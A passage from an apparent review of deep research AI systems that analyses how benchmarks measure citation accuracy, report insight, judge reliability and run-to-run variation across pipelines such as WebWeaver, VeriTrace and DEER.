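Replacing Qwen3-235B with Claude Sonnet 4 had a larger effect than showing the writer only the relevant records, but comparing the gains in percentage points favours the model change. Accuracy was already 86.7% before the records were restricted, so restricting them could have added at most 13.3 points. It removed about two-fifths of the failures, while changing the model removed about two-thirds. Measured by the share of failures removed, a good pipeline change is worth more than half as much as a change to a much stronger model.

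The 67-point range also depends on including a very small model. EviReport's accuracy barely changed when its designers replaced GPT-5 with other models, although that score doesn't measure citation accuracy. The spread among leading models is likely to be smaller than WebWeaver's, but it may still be large. The 11 commercial models that Onweller and colleagues tested ranged from 38.9% to 76.8%.

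Whole pipelines can differ more than these single changes suggest. WebWeaver led ScaffoldAgent by 26 points on DeepSeek-V3.2 but trailed it on Qwen3-32B, so the best pipeline for one model may not be the best for another.

Quality scores show the same kind of reversal. *VeriTrace* lists FS-Researcher at 53.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and WebWeaver at 50.6 with Qwen3-235B. When the VeriTrace team ran both systems on Qwen3.5-27B, WebWeaver scored 50.8 and FS-Researcher 48.0. Much of FS-Researcher's published lead apparently came from its model.

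### Insight against citation accuracy

VeriTrace was designed to produce deeper analysis, and on Qwen3.5-27B it scored 56.1 for insight, compared with WebWeaver's 51.3. Each figure is an average of three runs that differed little, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But this comparison covers only report quality, and the published citation scores come from a mixture of models.

| System and model | Insight | Citation accuracy |
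|---|---|---|
| VeriTrace, Qwen3.5-27B | 56.1 | 68.5% |
| VeriTrace, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6 | 73.3% |
| WebWeaver, Qwen3-235B | 51.0 | 78.3% |
| FS-Researcher, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.9 | 76.2% |

Both versions of VeriTrace score higher on insight than WebWeaver but lower on citation accuracy, which looks like a trade-off. This is plausibly because insight usually comes from combining sources, and a metric that checks each cited page separately penalises comparisons. VeriTrace specifies two to five references per insight, so it may produce many comparisons. ScaffoldAgent provides more direct evidence of a trade-off, since putting more weight on support raised its citation accuracy and lowered its report quality.

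The table can't establish a trade-off, however, because no two systems in it use the same model. WebWeaver's citation accuracy might also be below 70% on Qwen3.5-27B. Its 78.3% is uncertain too, since the conference version of the WebWeaver paper gives 75.7% for the same model, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points over three runs. VeriTrace's 73.3% is within one standard deviation of 75.7%, and VeriTrace's 68.5% comes from a single run.

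Other results are evidence against a trade-off between insight and citation accuracy. VeriTrace scored higher on both with DeepSeek-V4-Pro than with Qwen3.5-27B. WebWeaver's section-by-section writing also raised both. FS-Researcher nearly matches the Qwen3.5-27B version of VeriTrace on insight and has more accurate citations. Across the nine entries in VeriTrace's full comparison that have both scores, the correlation is weakly positive (about 0.27), but nine entries are too few to show a reliable relationship.

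*DEER* found a related tension between analysis and searching. It scored three models with and without web search on a scale of 1 to 10. The scores included analytical soundness, which is the quality of the reasoning, and information integrity, which is how well the cited pages support the report's claims.

| Model | Soundness without search | Soundness with search | Integrity without search | Integrity with search |
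|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 5.3 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |

All three models reasoned somewhat better without search. The researchers suggest that adding varied outside information can make a report's argument less clear. But GPT-5.2 reasoned only slightly worse with search, so the loss may be largely avoidable. The experiment also compares reports with and without retrieved evidence, so it does little to show whether a system that already searches must give up accurate citations to reason well.

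A proper test would run both pipelines on the same model and score both sets of reports with the same judge. It would also score comparisons and inferences separately from restated facts. Otherwise, a drop in accuracy could mean either that the analysis was poorly supported or that the report contained more comparisons and inferences, which the scoring penalises.

### Seven ways of making an outline

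*A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (Song, August 2026) tested whether good outlines reliably lead to good reports. If they did, designers could judge the outline and skip the expensive step of writing from it. The study compared three simple prompting methods with four systems designed around outlines, at the length of a single chapter, several chapters and a whole book. A judge model rated outlines for about 89 texts, then rated the prose each method produced for a much smaller set.

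Ratings of the outlines and ratings of the prose agreed only moderately. Rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.43 for overall quality, 0.45 between outline faithfulness and prose relevance, and 0.52 between outline consistency and prose coherence. The highest correlation, 0.58, was between outline relevance and prose relevance. In one table of results, the simplest method (a single request with no planning step) had the worst outlines, yet its prose ranked first on one of the two writing scales and second on the other.

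The evidence behind these figures is thin:

- **Few texts:** Each method wrote only nine texts, based on six samples.
- **Mostly fiction:** Eight of the nine texts were based on novels. The writing scales included qualities such as empathy and surprise, and none of them checked citations.
- **One model:** DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote everything and also judged it, and models tend to favour their own writing.
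- **Reversed task:** The methods extracted outlines from existing texts instead of planning new ones.
- **Incomplete systems:** Two of the four outline-based systems ran with an important component switched off.

The paper's two tables of outline ratings are also inconsistent, with CogWriter's outlines second among the seven methods in one and last at every length in the other. It is unclear how many observations each correlation covers. If each compares only the rankings of the seven methods, it would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold.

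The study's conclusion is still reasonable, because WebWeaver's results provide some evidence for it in research reports. On DeepResearchGym, a second round of revision raised the outline's rating for identifying its sources by 20 points, but raised the finished report's rating for support by only 1.4. The outline's rating alone would have suggested a much larger improvement in the report, although the reports already scored above 95 and had little room to improve.

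### How reliable the judges are

Almost every score for report quality comes from a judge model. *DEER* had five judge models grade 45 reports and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When each judge gave a single overall impression, agreement was 0.46. Giving the judges 101 detailed criteria lowered it to 0.33. Adding an expert's list of what a good report on that question should contain raised it to 0.55.

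The list also raised the share of comparisons in which the judges and human experts preferred the same report from 76% to 84%, slightly above the rate at which two experts agreed with each other (79%). Detailed criteria seem to help only when the judge knows enough about the subject to apply them. The judge in DeepResearch Bench gets no such list from an expert.

Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) found in *ReportLogic* that superficial features such as length often swayed ordinary judge models, and that judges in reasoning mode could overlook a broken link between a claim and its support. For example, a long clinic report that wrongly credits the extra nurses with the shorter waits might get a high mark from a judge that supplies the missing logic itself.

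Scores are hard to compare because the official leaderboard changed its judge and papers also use different judges. WebWeaver's quality scores came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, while *Dr.Credit* used Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same 100 tasks.

*DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) replaced the overall grades with small, specific criteria taken from expert reports. According to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), the benchmark has 132 tasks and 9,430 criteria, which took more than 400 hours of expert review. The criteria cover how much of the required information a report contains, how well it analyses that information and how clearly it is presented. This gives a judge less freedom than asking how insightful a report is. But none of the criteria categories covers citation support, so the newer benchmark can't replace the citation scores of the old one.

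### Uncited claims and pages that change

*DEER* checks some of the uncited claims that DeepResearch Bench leaves out. It identifies the earlier sentences that a claim depends on and applies their citations to it. In its example, a report cites a source for solar cells that reached efficiencies above 45%, then explains the increase in the next sentence without a citation. *DEER* checks that explanation against the same source. In the clinic report, an uncited sentence saying that the trial had no control group would inherit the citation to E17.

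This catches more errors, but the checker doesn't test a claim if it can't find a source for it anywhere in the report. *DEER* gives the example of an unsourced statement that solar panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane. Details that a model adds from memory often lack a source in the same way. The model also makes mistakes in deciding which claims it can check, scoring 79 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed claims and false alarms.

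The ranking of two systems can depend on what a benchmark counts. On DeepResearch Bench, Google's deep research product had slightly more accurate citations than OpenAI's (78.3% against 75.0%). On *DEER*'s measure of information integrity, which includes some uncited claims and combines several tests, OpenAI's product scored higher (7.0 against 5.9).

Web pages also change after a system reads them. DeepResearch Bench's checker fetches each cited page when it scores the report. If the clinics later corrected the second waiting time on their page from 43 to 44 minutes, a sentence that matched the original page would fail. A system scored months after it wrote its reports is at a disadvantage compared with one scored the same day. Checking against the stored evidence records would avoid this, but the results would then depend on the system having copied the pages correctly.

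### Variation between runs

Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, sent the same cybersecurity question to Google's deep research system ten times on one day in April 2026. They compared every pair of reports by overlap:

overlap = items in both reports ÷ items in either report

The median overlap between two reports was 0.12 for named things such as people and products, and just over 0.01 for cited web addresses. A typical report cited 79 addresses, so two reports typically shared only one or two.

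The experiment shows that a user who checks one report learns little about the citations they would get by asking again. However, it covers only one question and one system, and different addresses can lead to the same document or support the same claim. It also doesn't show that any of the reports were wrong.

Averages over 100 tasks vary little between runs. The standard deviation of WebWeaver's citation accuracy over three runs was between 0.5 and 3.1 points, depending on the model. A difference of two or three points between systems that each ran once could therefore easily be chance, but the 16-point gap between Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4 is too large to be chance.

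### Results from a system's own designers

Most of the comparisons between systems come from a team that built one of them. That team knows how to get the best out of its own system and may run the others with less suitable settings. VeriTrace's matched comparison is fairer than most because all the systems used the same model, but VeriTrace's designers chose that model and set up the rival systems themselves.

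Human reviewers offer a partial check. In a blind comparison, three doctoral students preferred WebWeaver's use of evidence to that of Google's product in 76% of cases. Four doctoral students who had not worked on VeriTrace also preferred its reports overall. These studies used only 15 and 20 tasks, and each system's developers ran their own study.

Systems that rank high on a leaderboard for report quality can still cite poorly in outside tests. Hirsch and colleagues traced the three top-ranked open systems on DeepResearch Bench, and the worst of them had a citation recall of only 7.1%.

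### The latest scores

Few systems from the second half of 2026 have reported citation results. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, from September, gives quality scores on DeepResearch Bench but states that it omits the citation scores. *Dr.Credit*, also from September, reports only quality on that benchmark. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, from October, still uses DeepResearch Bench's citation accuracy and effective citations as its measures.

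The newest benchmarks mostly measure coverage. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, built trees of related knowledge from Wikipedia and used them to write 44,102 criteria for 144 tasks. They score how many major directions a report covers (breadth) and how far it follows each one (depth), and combine the two:

overall coverage = √(breadth × depth)

An agent with 80% breadth and 40% depth would score about 57%, the same as the best of the 16 agents tested. The top score on Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* leaderboard, which uses 130 of that benchmark's tasks, is 56.1%. Even the leading systems therefore fall well short of the content these benchmarks require. Neither score measures the accuracy of the systems' citations.

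Most of the citation figures come from models that their makers have since replaced. These include WebWeaver's results with Claude Sonnet 4 and the Qwen3 models, FS-Researcher's with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *DEER*'s with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The commercial models in the web-address tests and the OpenAI models in the AI-Q and MS-Agent traces have also been replaced. VeriTrace's 73.3% comes from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the newest model in these comparisons.

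Newer models probably follow long procedures more reliably, an ability Qwen3-30B seems to have lacked, but they don't necessarily cite more accurately. WebWeaver with Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, scored almost 19 points higher than VeriTrace with the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Habits such as GPT-5's grouping of citations at the end of a paragraph can also lower the score, even when the model understands its sources well.
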